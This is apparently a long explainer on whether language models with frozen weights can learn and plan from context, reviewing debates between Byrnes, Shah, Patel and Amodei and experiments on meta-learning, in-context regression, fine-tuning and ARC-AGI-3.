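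Patel compares prompting to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student tries once, makes a mistake and leaves. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. No set of notes, however good, would produce a saxophonist. The comparison somewhat understates what language models can do, since their training gives them the equivalent of years of practice at writing. A closer comparison would be giving the notes to an experienced clarinettist, who might do quite well. But playing an instrument is a good example of a skill that is hard to put into words, and Patel thinks the same is true of many office skills.

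In his experience, models do learn within a session. When he drafted an essay with one, its first four paragraphs were bad and he rewrote them. Its suggestions were good after that, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. Summaries didn't solve the problem. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement that he and the model had worked hard on, because the summary left out the reason for it.

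The same essay praises the models' reasoning. Patel had read how they break a problem down, notice an unproductive line of thought and correct themselves. This resembles search, although the models couldn't keep what they learned. It is only one user's experience with models from the first half of 2025, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that planning needs lasting change.

AI companies were paying for training environments that teach models to use web browsers or build financial models in Excel. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel added that this is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, AGI isn't close. He agrees that it makes sense to train common skills once and share them among all users, but nobody will build a training program for every task that depends on the details of one workplace. For example, a biologist he met at a dinner has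 to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one, and the answer depends partly on how her laboratory prepares slides.

The choice he offers is a little too stark, since a company might train skills into its models now because it wants to sell those skills before on-the-job learning arrives. His forecasts are also less pessimistic than his argument sounds. In June he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any office job as easily as a person does. In December he expected some lab to release an early form of continual learning in 2026, and expected the human level to take another five to ten years.

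Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that people probably learn on the job by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, a process much like reinforcement learning. Models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each example, but he saw these as differences of degree that were already shrinking. He thought that fine-tuning (extra training) with a bit of reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast tasks, but that no company had yet made this easy to do. He also thought that most of the models' failures in programming had causes other than a lack of learning.

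People inside AI companies also disagree. Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, sided with Patel. Amodei said in August 2025 that some evidence suggested continual learning was easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

### Databases of notes

Several readers asked Byrnes why stored notes don't count as learning. If a program records a user's favourite colour in a database and looks it up a year later, it has information it didn't have before.

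Byrnes answered with a thought experiment about Grog, a man from 30,000 BC who is given a database of 1,000 textbooks and asked to invent a cheaper laser range-finder. Grog looks up a rule about eye safety but doesn't know what a laser, a pulse, or a nanosecond is. He would need years of study before he could use the database. The reader objected that a language model already understands lasers, and that textbooks explain how facts connect. Byrnes replied that the reader would be in Grog's position if he woke up in 2100 and had to build a device from sciences that don't exist yet.

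This works for new sciences, but most notes aren't about those. A note that one client's files are in two drawers uses only concepts that a language model already has. For that kind of knowledge, the obstacles are more ordinary. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum post by a software developer, describes giving every new Claude session a short file of notes, with longer documentation for it to search. This works reasonably well, and the developer blames its failures on the models' limited skill at writing and using notes. The model has to judge what a fresh copy of itself would not know and write that down in as few words as possible.

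Another commenter also challenged Byrnes on new concepts, arguing that a model could write an explanation of matrices in terms it already understands, and that later passes could start from that explanation instead of the whole textbook. Reinforcement learning could train the model to write explanations that suit its own early layers, and to try another when one fails. Byrnes doubts that any text could explain eigenvectors within a single forward pass to a model that had never seen linear algebra. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* leans toward his view, judging that in-context learning probably recombines ideas the model already has. The commenter agreed that current models would fail the linear algebra test, but thought later ones might pass and that automating AI research may not require concepts that new. Only an experiment like the one Byrnes proposed could settle how much a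 good explanation helps.

### Turning context into weights

The other main objection is that developers can move what a model learns in context into its weights. One commenter pointed to a method that Sakana AI published in February 2026. In this method, a second network reads a document and produces a small set of extra weights for the language model, without separate training for each document. Other readers suggested collecting a model's successful work over three or four months and including it in the next training run.

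Byrnes thought the Sakana work was clever but didn't consider it real continual learning, because he doubted it could build up new understanding. He accepts that a loop that keeps collecting data and training on it would be a continual learning algorithm, though he expects a closed loop of language models to fail at inventing useful concepts. If such a loop did work, his claim about frozen networks would still hold, since the weights would be changing, but the claim would matter much less in practice.

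The same commenter also pointed out that developers can freeze a system that has been learning. If the system understands linear algebra, a frozen copy still understands it and can plan with it. Freezing only prevents further learning. A model updated every month could plan with concepts from last month's work, but if Byrnes is right, a problem that needs five new concepts in a row could take it five months.

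## The view that context does for a network what a lifetime does for a person

Some researchers think training did for a network roughly what evolution and early development did for a person. In their view, the network's counterpart to a lifetime starts after release, when it learns through its activations and any notes it can read and write. They therefore disagree with Byrnes, who compares a frozen network to a brain whose synapses have stopped changing.

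| In the network | Byrnes's counterpart in people | Counterpart on the rival view |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Learning during a lifetime | Evolution and early development |
| Frozen weights | Synapses that have stopped changing | Genes and the inborn abilities they build |
| Activations and notes | Thoughts held in mind for a moment | What a person learns while living |

On the rival view, a planner can have a part that never changes in use. Benito was able to plan while looking for housing for 13 people, even though his genes stayed the same throughout. If context can do for a network what a lifetime of learning does for a person, people remain a fair comparison for frozen networks, and Wentworth's argument from human search keeps most of its force.

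### Training as evolution

Byrnes argued against this comparison in 2021, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He disputed a three-part prediction: an automated search such as training will find the algorithm for AGI, the search will do most of the design work, and the algorithm will then run without further help from the search. Evolution and the brain fit all three parts, since a person can answer a hard question without waiting for evolution to improve her descendants. Lifetime learning doesn't fit the last part, because a person's synapses change while she thinks, and Byrnes says that without those changes she would be like an amnesiac.

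Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defended the comparison in the comments. He compared natural selection to the training algorithm, and the human brain to what training produces. He agreed that the brain has a further learning process of its own, but thought the comparison still held. Another reader, who had seen a draft, argued that training shapes a network's large-scale structure, such as which layers handle vision, much as evolution laid out the regions of the brain. That reader also expected later systems to change their own weights while in use, following a rule learned during training.

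Byrnes's best argument against the comparison is that training can reward a network for what it already knows instead of for learning from context. Suppose developers train a network to read a biology textbook and answer questions about it. The network can succeed by learning from the book or by already knowing biology, and the more it already knows, the less it gains from being able to learn. A network's weights have room to store the biology. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, far less than the neocortex can probably store, so evolution had to produce a brain that learns. The neocortex has more than 100 trillion synapses. Byrnes warns that nobody knows how to convert synapses into stored information, but even at a hundredth of a bit each, they would hold 125 gigabytes.

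This difference between training and evolution is real, but its effect depends on the training tasks. If each task contains details that never appeared before, such as the terms of a new contract, training rewards a network for learning them on the spot, however much its weights can store. Another commenter thought that slow progress in meta-learning had made the evolutionary route seem to require more computation, perhaps 10³³ operations instead of 10²⁸, but had not ruled it out.

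### Learning by editing memory

Byrnes wrote that a person working on a hard question needs what she learns in the first half of the work to do the second half, and that GPT-3 doesn't work this way. Shah replied that GPT-3 does work this way when its prompt contains a few worked examples. The processing that interprets the examples also shapes the answer.

Byrnes, who puts more weight on lifelong learning than almost anyone in this debate, concedes that one kind of human search doesn't depend on it. Somebody who has never seen or imagined a banana hat would understand one immediately, including roughly what it weighs, by combining what she knows about bananas and hats. Byrnes describes this as a search through a vast space of possible combinations that involves no change to synapses, and he thinks it is a fair counterpart to what GPT-3 does with its activations.

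Byrnes and Shah disagree about building up new knowledge. Byrnes said that nobody can learn linear algebra without editing synapses. Shah thought this was true of people but not of AI systems. A network could learn linear algebra by reading from and writing to an external memory. Or developers could use a recurrent network, which passes its activations from each step to the next, and make that running state very large, so that it would serve the function that synapses serve in people.

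Shah also doubted that people can stack new ideas on old ones without limit, which was the standard Byrnes was setting. He wrote that mathematicians perhaps come close, but that hardly anyone does so without paper.

Byrnes answered with the example of someone who takes a job repairing bicycles. After a while she knows thousands of connected things, such as how a loose chain looks, how it feels to the rider and what it does to her fingers. He argued that the main trouble with working memory, paper or a recurrent state is how it stores knowledge, rather than how much it can hold. The brain stores knowledge in a form that comes to mind when it is relevant. A programmer may believe that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac, but when she sees a file path, she remembers the exception without looking for it. Information on paper lacks this structure, so it slows her down more as it accumulates.

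This is a good objection to a large store of files outside the context window. A note that one client's contracts are in two drawers helps only if the system opens it when that client's contract arrives. The objection is weaker for notes inside the window, because a transformer compares each new piece of text with everything already there, without a separate retrieval step. Experiments are needed to determine whether it uses a very full window well.

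Shah said the central disagreement was whether anyone could build a reasonably efficient AGI that doesn't edit its own weights after training. He thought someone could. It wouldn't have surprised him if constant editing turned out to be the most efficient method, but it would have if the advantage was many orders of magnitude. Byrnes accepted the question but wanted to replace "efficient" with "effective". He thought that a system unable to add to its structured knowledge would fail at some tasks no matter how much computation it had. His test was whether it could do alignment research, which requires remembering that an idea has failed before, or that it almost works but lacks one ingredient.

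### Two stores of knowledge

Byrnes also found it strange that a system would keep part of its picture of the world in weights and the rest in activations. If the system discovers that something it learned in training is false, the activations somehow have to override the weights. A third participant agreed, saying that a system that learns English in training and French after release would have two completely different mechanisms for the same kind of skill.

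Shah found such a split plausible. He expected weights to hold general reasoning abilities, while most facts and background knowledge would move into memory. He pointed out that people may have a similar split. Adults seem to learn languages by a different process from children, and according to one theory, sleep transfers the day's experiences into synapses, so learning within a day relies less on synaptic change.

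If a network learned a client's old name in training, a note with the new name will usually be enough to correct it. A correction with many consequences is harder. Suppose a new law changes how an office must treat every contract with a public body. Somebody who has practised under the new law has ready answers for the usual cases. A network with the old law in its weights and the new one in its notes has to work out each consequence when it comes up, without reverting to the old answers. Moving facts out of the weights therefore tends to increase the work at the time of use, whether by search or by some simpler kind of inference.

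But Shah didn't expect weights to stay fixed for long. He imagined cycles of training and deployment, with each deployment lasting days or more, and an automatic process that would move what the system had learned out of memory and into its weights. The third participant said this would count as a system editing its own weights, a label Shah didn't mind. The participant also asked why the system shouldn't do this all the time, since it learns by predicting data and needn't wait for feedback.

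By this point, the two sides differed mainly over how long a system can work between updates. Byrnes thinks people need their synapses to change within a single conversation, while Shah thought an AI system could go for days without changing its weights. AI companies now leave a released model's weights unchanged for months, which is a harder test of context than the one Shah proposed.

### A small network that learned with fixed weights

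In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, described an experiment that shows how a network can learn without changing its weights. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* proposes that the chemical dopamine slowly trains connections by reward in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning. It also proposes that the trained region then runs a second, faster learning process in its activity alone.

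Wang and colleagues tested the idea on a recurrent network with 48 memory units. At each step, the network received its current observation, its previous action and the reward that followed. They trained its weights over many episodes with ordinary model-free reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions without a built-in model of the task. Each episode was a new problem of the same general kind. They then fixed the weights and gave the network problems it hadn't seen.

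In the simplest task, called a bandit problem after the slot machine, the network repeatedly chose between two levers that paid out with different, unknown probabilities. The probabilities changed from episode to episode, so a stored preference for the left lever was useless. The network's weights were fixed, but its activations held a record of which lever had paid. It tried both levers and then settled on the better one, taking longer when the two were nearly equal. It did about as well as standard algorithms that people had designed for bandits.

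The two-step task tested for planning. The player picks one of two buttons. Button 1 leads to room A 80% of the time and to room B 20% of the time, and button 2 does the reverse. One room gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the rooms have a 2.5% chance of swapping these reward probabilities before each trial.

Suppose the player presses button 1, lands in room B by bad luck, and gets a reward. A player who simply repeats whatever was rewarded presses button 1 again. A player who uses a model of the task sees that room B is probably the good one and presses button 2, which usually leads there. If both rooms seemed equally likely to be the good one beforehand, a reward in room B makes it 90% likely that B is the good room. Ignoring the small chance of a swap, the odds of a reward on the next trial are

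button 2: 0.9 × (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) + 0.1 × (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.692

button 1: 1 − 0.692 = 0.308

The trained network's choices followed the second player's pattern, although the algorithm that trained it was model-free. Training had slowly set the weights, and this produced a faster process that behaved quite differently from the training algorithm.

The experiment also avoids the conflict that Byrnes described between knowing and learning. Because the payouts kept changing, the network couldn't store them and had to learn them each time. But it had very little to learn, because the odds for the buttons were fixed and a perfect player only has to track the probability that room B is currently the good one. A course in linear algebra requires learning much more than that, so the result supports the possibility of learning in activations but doesn't show how much a network can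 learn this way.

### Whether the network was learning or searching

In 2020, a forum post presented these results as a case of learning algorithms emerging spontaneously inside a trained network, and readers took them as evidence that mesa-optimizers were likely. Shah objected that anyone who knew basic reinforcement learning theory should have expected them. A player who doesn't know which lever is better has to base their choices on past rewards, so the best policy depends on history. Training tends to find good policies, so it found one that depends on history. Shah was willing to call this learning in activations but thought it was almost no evidence that the weights encoded a search.

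A simple rule for the bandit shows what he meant. Suppose one lever pays 90% of the time and the other 10%. A player who ignores the past wins half the time on average. Now suppose she stays with a lever after a win and switches after a loss. From the second trial on, she will be at the better lever 90% of the time, and she will win

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

of her trials. All she has to remember is her last choice and its result. Calling this learning is reasonable, but like the image-picking rule described earlier, it involves no search.

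Hubinger agreed that the results revealed nothing about the network's internal structure, even though *Risks from Learned Optimization* had called this line of work the closest that machine learning had come to producing mesa-optimizers. The forum post's author replied that the two-step task was meant to distinguish planning from habit. He also pointed to a closely related OpenAI network that learned to solve mazes, and found it hard to imagine how that network could locate exits quickly and reliably without something that deserved to be called search.

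The two-step task is not decisive evidence of planning, because a table with four entries can produce the same pattern. The table assigns a button to each combination of two rooms and two results. After a reward, the player presses the button that usually leads to the room she was just in, and otherwise she presses the other button. Between swaps, she presses the better button 90% of the time and gets a reward on 69.2% of trials, against 74% for a player who always knows which room is good. After a reward in the room her button rarely leads to, she switches buttons, just as a planner would, but she may only be looking up responses worked out during training. A maze is better evidence, since a table would need entries for a huge number of layouts, though simple rules such as following a wall can also find exits.

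Another participant in the 2020 discussion distinguished task learning from task location, in which a network only has to recognize which of many familiar tasks it is facing. Wang's network had been trained on the same family of bandits and might only have had to locate the new one within it. The participant admitted that there is no sharp line between the two. The distinction matters for the comparison with people because a frozen network that can only locate tasks cannot do anything like learning a new trade.

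Researchers have to examine a network's activations as well as its choices to find out whether it plans. Bush and colleagues did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and found evidence of internal planning in an agent trained with model-free methods. This supports the claim that such training can produce search, but it doesn't show that Wang's much smaller network searched.

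### Amodei on longer contexts

Dario Amodei doesn't fully accept either mapping. In a February 2026 conversation with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he noted that models train on trillions of tokens, while people hear or read far fewer words. He explained the difference by evolution, which gives people a brain with its regions already connected, whereas a network starts from random weights. He therefore placed training somewhere between evolution and human learning. He placed in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning, and called it a little weaker and shorter-term than learning on the job.

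Amodei thought that broad training and in-context learning "may just be enough" to produce his country of geniuses in a datacenter. He wasn't sure, but he expected them to get most of the way there. As an example, he said that early language models, given a list of house sizes and prices, could continue the pattern, in effect fitting a line to data they had never seen. Patel had complained that training models to use particular office programs makes no sense if they will soon learn on the job. Amodei answered that Anthropic trains its models on many tasks to get this kind of generalization, not to cover every skill, though he couldn't speak for other companies.

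Patel asked about his video editors, who spend months learning what he and his audience like. Amodei replied that a sufficiently capable model could study the earlier interviews, the history of edits and the audience's reactions, and ask Patel and his staff questions. He said that programming already works like this. A new employee might need six months to understand a company's code, while a model reads the code into its context. Patel thought programming was a special case, because the code serves as an external memory and most jobs have nothing like it. This seriously limits Amodei's example, because an editor's sense of when a pause is funny may never have been written down, and a longer context wouldn't supply it.

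According to Amodei, a million tokens can amount to days of human learning. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, in just over six days. Six months of working days at that rate would come to about 20 million tokens, ten times the largest context windows that Transformer reported. Reading is only part of what a new employee does in six months, so this figure is a rough guide to how much text a context would have to hold and doesn't account for practice.

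Patel objected that context windows had grown from about 2,000 to 128,000 tokens between 2020 and 2023 but not much since, and that people saw models get worse as the window filled up. Companies now offer longer windows than he suggested, but his second point is about whether models can use them. Amodei said models may do worse when developers train them on short contexts and then run them on long ones. He regarded longer contexts as an engineering problem, mostly one of training on them and storing the necessary activations in memory while the model runs. He offered no measurements, and he runs a company that sells these models.

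Amodei also said that Anthropic was working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two. He mentioned longer context as one method, so he may count systems whose weights never change as continual learning. He guessed that it would take one to three years for a model to match a human editor with six months on the job, and called this roughly a 50/50 hunch.

A six-month context would also change how much a frozen network has to work out afresh. In the earlier example with invented figures, storing an answer was worthwhile from the 21st case onward. At five cases a week, a six-month context would contain about 130 cases. The network could work out the answer once and reuse it, as a person does, though it would have to find that answer among about 20 million tokens each time.

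## What language models learn in context and what they learn in weights

Amodei's house-price example is the kind of in-context learning that researchers understand best. A transformer can fit a line to a list of sizes and prices through a process in its activations that is roughly like the way training adjusts weights.

### Fitting a line inside a transformer

Most networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Suppose somebody wants to predict the price y of a flat from its size x with the rule y = wx, and has N examples to find w from. One step of gradient descent on the average squared error changes w by

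Δw = −(η / N) Σ (w xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

where η sets the size of the step. Take two flats, one of size 1 that sold for 3 and one of size 2 that sold for 6, so that the right w is 3. Starting from w = 0 with η = 0.2, the first step gives 1.5, the second 2.25 and the third 2.625. The predicted price of a flat of size 4 goes from 6 to 9 to 10.5, on its way to 12.

A system can get the same predictions without storing w anywhere. Starting from w = 0, the prediction for a new input x after one step is

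ŷ = (η / N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ x)

The predicted price is the sum of the old prices, each multiplied by its old size and by the new size. Attention, the operation that lets a transformer compare each piece of its input with the others, produces such sums. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, wrote down weights that make a simplified attention layer perform exactly one step of gradient descent. They then trained a layer of the same design from scratch on random regression problems. On 10,000 new problems, its predictions matched those of gradient descent almost perfectly. Averaging the trained weights with the handwritten ones, after a simple rescaling, did not reduce accuracy.

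Stacking layers adds steps of gradient descent. Networks with two and five layers did better than plain gradient descent with the same number of steps, and they behaved like a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. The match was looser in networks closer to the standard transformer design. Von Oswald and colleagues call their trained networks mesa-optimizers, but they warn that their evidence comes from small transformers and simple regression, and that in-context learning in large models may also involve other mechanisms.

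The term "mesa-optimizer" fits the one-layer case only loosely, because the layer evaluates a fixed formula. Sourbut objected that Wentworth's definition of search would include systems like this. A five-layer network that improves an estimate step by step is closer to Hubinger's definition. But it is still fitting a line to data, and a system can do that well without being able to plan a trip to the grocery store.

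A later paper, *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023), argues that transformers learn a second-order method instead of gradient descent. A second-order method also takes account of how sharply the error curves. In the example with the flats, the curvature is the average of x², or 2.5. Dividing the gradient by 2.5 takes w from 0 to 3 in a single step.

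The limit of roughly one update per layer matters less with a better method, because each update makes more progress. But linear regression is unusually well suited to such methods, and the deep Q-network in Byrnes's example isn't linear.

A transformer can also perform more steps by writing out intermediate results. In *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025), the network writes a series of estimates to arrive at the hidden weights of the regression problem, whereas earlier experiments required only a prediction. Byrnes had argued that too little information passes from one forward pass to the next for this to work on a large scale. Each estimate in this experiment is only a short list of numbers, so the result doesn't show how to overcome that limit.

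### Trial and error with fixed weights

A list of flats and prices includes the right answers, whereas the Q-network has to find its answers by trial and error. Algorithm distillation, the method Byrnes doubts, is an attempt to make a frozen transformer learn by trial and error too.

For *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained ordinary reinforcement learning programs on thousands of small tasks and saved every observation, action and reward, from the first poor attempts to the last expert ones. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from a long stretch of the history before it. Because the programs improve over that history, a transformer that predicts well has to choose slightly better actions than the ones it has just observed.

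One task was a dark room of 9 by 9 squares with an invisible goal. The player knew its own coordinates, had 20 moves per episode, and got a reward for reaching the goal. With its weights fixed and the goal in a location it had not trained on, the transformer improved from one episode to the next until it played about as well as possible. In a harder version, the player had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, with 6,561 possible combinations of locations. The transformer had trained on fewer than 2,000 of them and did almost perfectly on a selection that was mostly new to it. A second transformer, trained only on expert play, mostly failed to learn. The first transformer also needed less experience than its teachers, although the teachers ended up slightly better.

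The experiment shows that a transformer trained this way can do more than replay what it has seen. Another test, with ten levers, also showed this. The levers that gave rewards were nearly always odd-numbered during training and nearly always even-numbered in the test, yet the transformer did almost as well as the algorithm it had copied.

Byrnes's doubt is harder to dismiss, because the tasks give a player little to learn. The location of a goal on one of 81 squares amounts to 6.3 bits, and the locations of a key and a door to 12.7. Once the player has found them, it only has to remember where they were. A fixed strategy of searching the room in a sensible order and then returning to where the reward was would do very well, and a transformer could have copied that strategy from its teachers. The context needed to cover two to four episodes, or at most 200 moves in the grid tasks, whereas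 Byrnes's argument concerned a million steps of learning Breakout.

The player in the dark room also searches, but it does so by moving around the room, trying squares and seeing what reward each gives. It has no map for comparing routes before it moves, at least until it has found the goal, and then the route is trivial.

### The same fact in the prompt and in the weights

Office work often involves new facts, which a language model can learn from its prompt or through fine-tuning. If changing weights were simply the better way to learn, fine-tuning should give better results than prompting.

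Language models often generalize worse from fine-tuning than from text in their context. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, taught Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts in both ways. One set described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of a film called *A Journey Through Time*. For the celebrities in the test, the training sentences always put the name before the description. The test gave the description and offered four names. With all the sentences in its context, the model was nearly always right. After fine-tuning on the same sentences, it was nearly always wrong, far worse than guessing. It kept choosing names it had learned to produce at the end of other sentences.

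The weights held the information, but only in a form that let the model answer the question in one direction. When the sentence was in context, the model could turn it around with a very small inference at the time of use.

Lampinen and colleagues then had the model read the material in context and write out rephrasings, reversals and consequences, which they added to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model now did about as well on the celebrities as the model with everything in its prompt, and better on some other tests. This is amortization, because the developer has the inferences worked out in advance, as part of training.

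The advantage of context was smaller for nonsense comparisons, such as whether "glon" are less dangerous than "femp". It was also smaller in a larger invented world of 110 categories, where fine-tuning alone gave some reversals above chance, possibly because other sentences supported the same conclusion. Context hardly helped with categories about which the model had learned only one fact. The researchers also had to cut the largest sets of documents to an eighth before putting them in the prompt, partly because the model performed worse as the context grew. All of these results come from one 2024 model.

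Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, found a similar gap in Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. They wrote 75 invented news items and 375 multiple-choice questions about what followed from them. In one item, mathematicians define the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and the model has to work out the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. The two smallest models struggled even when they could read the item. Models with 3 billion or more weights did well when they could read it but poorly after plain fine-tuning on it.

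The most effective method was for the model to write questions about a news item, answer them with the item in context, and then train on the questions and answers alone. In mathematics and programming, this brought the larger models close to their performance with the item in context. The method worked less well for discoveries, sports records and political events.

When the researchers left the news item in front of each question and answer during training, nearly all of the benefit disappeared. They suggest that a model that can read the news already predicts the answer, so training has hardly any error left to correct. For the same reason, a model that trains on a whole textbook chapter at once may learn less than expected from exercises that follow the definitions they use.

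Fine-tuning isn't always so brittle. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* that earlier comparisons had used models of different sizes. When they held the model and the number of examples constant, fine-tuned models generalized well to unfamiliar kinds of data. But their experiments adapted models to a task, and a task such as sorting reviews into good and bad doesn't require a model to draw conclusions from a new fact.

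These results pose problems for both sides of the dispute between Byrnes and Shah. Plain fine-tuning on a handful of sentences doesn't give the ready recall that Byrnes values in synaptic change, so people's brains must do more with a day's experience than take a few gradient steps on the raw material. The results fit Shah's view better, in which weights hold general abilities and memory holds recent facts. But weights can also hold usable new facts when the fine-tuning data includes extra inferences drawn from those facts.

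### What training rewards

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports that, as training continued, transformers came to rely more on knowledge stored in their weights than on learning from context. Byrnes had warned that this could happen.

Researchers trained small transformers to label handwritten characters. Each problem showed eight characters with their labels, followed by a ninth without one. The network could copy the label of a matching character among the eight, or it could memorize the labels, which stayed the same throughout training. To find out which method a network was using, the researchers tested it on some problems with randomly reassigned labels, which it could solve only by copying, and on others with no matching character, which it could solve only from memory.

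The networks first learned to copy answers from the context. With much longer training, they slowly lost that ability and relied instead on what they had memorized in their weights, while the error on the training problems kept falling. Earlier researchers missed the decline because they stopped after about 500,000 steps, whereas Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million. Making the networks deeper didn't prevent the decline.

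The break-even calculation for the commute suggests roughly why copying faded. The standard set had 1,600 kinds of character with 20 images each, and training ran so long that each image appeared thousands of times, so memorizing them was bound to become worthwhile eventually. By the same calculation, copying should last longer when each case is rarer, and it did. Copying faded more gradually with 12,800 kinds of character. It also arrived and faded later when a few characters were common and most were rare, as words are in ordinary text, but when the mixture was extremely uneven, the network never learned to copy.

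A penalty on large weights also seemed to preserve copying, up to a point. Copying was the more general of the two solutions, so this is a small piece of evidence in the old argument between Vendrov and Bushnaq over whether a preference for small weights amounts to a preference for general solutions. But copying is only a way of looking things up, and nobody has shown that the same penalty would favour a planner.

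### The same trade-off in people

People respond to repetition and variety much as small transformers do. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2025) gave 530 people and many small transformers versions of one task. A ring shows seven pictures and seven numbers, with another picture in the middle. The right answer is the number three places clockwise from the ring picture that matches the middle one. Participants were not told this rule, but they could work it out from feedback or memorize which number went with which picture.

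Some groups saw all the pictures equally often. In the most repetitive condition, one picture made up 92% of the trials. The researchers then tested the rule with new pictures, and tested memory by showing an old picture without its match in the ring.

| Learner and training | Correct on new pictures | Correct from memory |
|---|---|---|
| People, varied | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| People, repetitive | 17.0% | 97.4% |
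| Transformers, varied | about 100% | about 10% (chance) |
| Transformers, repetitive | about 10% (chance) | nearly 100% |

Training that was half varied and half repetitive made it possible to learn both methods, and about a third of the people and 62% of the transformers did. People benefited more from the varied trials when those came first, but transformers trained on the two halves in sequence lost the first method as they learned the second.

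Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield also looked inside a transformer that had learned the rule. Its first layer attached a description of each picture to the number three places later, and its second layer found the number whose description matched the picture in the middle. To study people, the researchers blurred the screen and let participants uncover a small part of it with the mouse. Those who had learned the rule usually went to the matching picture and then to its number. The researchers call the matching step a search, but it involves no planning. It compares a question with stored items, like looking up a name in a telephone book. They also trained transformers to infer that A is greater than C from "A is greater than B" and "B is greater than C", and variety again favoured working out the answer from the context.

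*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) starts from experiments in which people learned simple associations almost at once when they could hold them in mind, but remembered them less well later. People who had more to keep track of learned slowly and retained more. The researchers found the same trade-off in a network that could learn both in context and in its weights. Weights change in response to errors, and learning in context produced few errors, so the network retained little once the context was gone. When the researchers blocked its attention to some of the examples, it made more mistakes and remembered more. Park and colleagues' trouble with news items that precede the exercises looks like another case of this.

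The same study gives the clearest example of learning that happened in context but not through weight changes. Participants in an earlier experiment had to learn where coloured animals belonged on a 5 by 5 grid. The colour fixed one coordinate and the animal the other, so someone who knew the coordinates for "blue" and "alligator" could place a blue alligator without having seen one. People saw nine of the 25 combinations. When these were grouped by colour or by animal, 47 out of 58 people could place the rest, compared with 36 out of 60 when they were shuffled. A network that could only adjust its weights learned the nine but failed on the other 16. A network trained on many such grids could place the other 16 from context. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also did well with only the nine examples in their prompts, and like people they did better when the examples were grouped.

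Placing a blue alligator requires working out an answer, since none is stored. But this takes two steps and there is only one sensible way to do it, so it needs very little search.

The researchers also rotated the grid, so that both coordinates depended on colour and animal together and no short rule fitted. Learning from context then mostly failed, and the small network relied on gradual weight changes instead. A deployed language model can't do that because its weights are frozen. Patel's biologist may face this kind of task. If telling a macrophage from a lookalike takes many faint cues that nobody can put into a rule, she can learn it from a few hundred slides, but a frozen model may never learn it, however many labelled slides it has in its context. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are old models, so their failure on the rotated grid is weak evidence of how well current models would do.

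### One language from one book

Byrnes proposed using linear algebra textbooks to test whether a frozen model can learn a whole subject from its context. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) describes the nearest experiment, which tested translation to and from Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. Language models were given a grammar, a word list and some translated sentences. The best model scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang on a measure of spelling overlap with reference translations. One person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

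Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated a grammar book's explanations from its example sentences in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* and found that nearly all of the improvement in translation came from the examples. This weakens the earlier impression that a model could read a grammar and apply it. Matching a new sentence against translated ones is closer to finding the right label among eight characters than to deriving a translation from rules.

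That weakens the experiment as evidence against Byrnes. It was also not a full test of his claim, because a model trained on thousands of linguistics books has already learned what a verb ending is. The models were also much weaker than those of 2026, which can write out long reasoning about a rule before applying it.

### Unfamiliar games

A better test of learning in use would give a model something it has never seen and make it work out the rules. ARC-AGI-3 does this with small interactive games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover how each game works and what counts as winning by acting in it. People can solve all of the games. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the best score by a leading model was 0.50% when the test came out in March.

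At that point ARC-AGI-3 looked like strong support for Byrnes and Patel. The models could write programs and pass examinations, but could hardly begin a game that an ordinary person works out in one sitting. But in July the foundation measured 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On 3 September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves to the game. With a second harness, which used context-management features designed by OpenAI, the model scored 99.9%.

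Only the standard figure allows a fair comparison with other companies' models, and the foundation treats it that way. The gap between the two figures is more informative here, because both are for the same model and differ only in how the software handled its context. A player who forgets what she tried in the first ten minutes will try it again, and a frozen model can keep what it learns about a game only in its context. On these games, context turned out to be a workable substitute for the memory that people get from their synapses.

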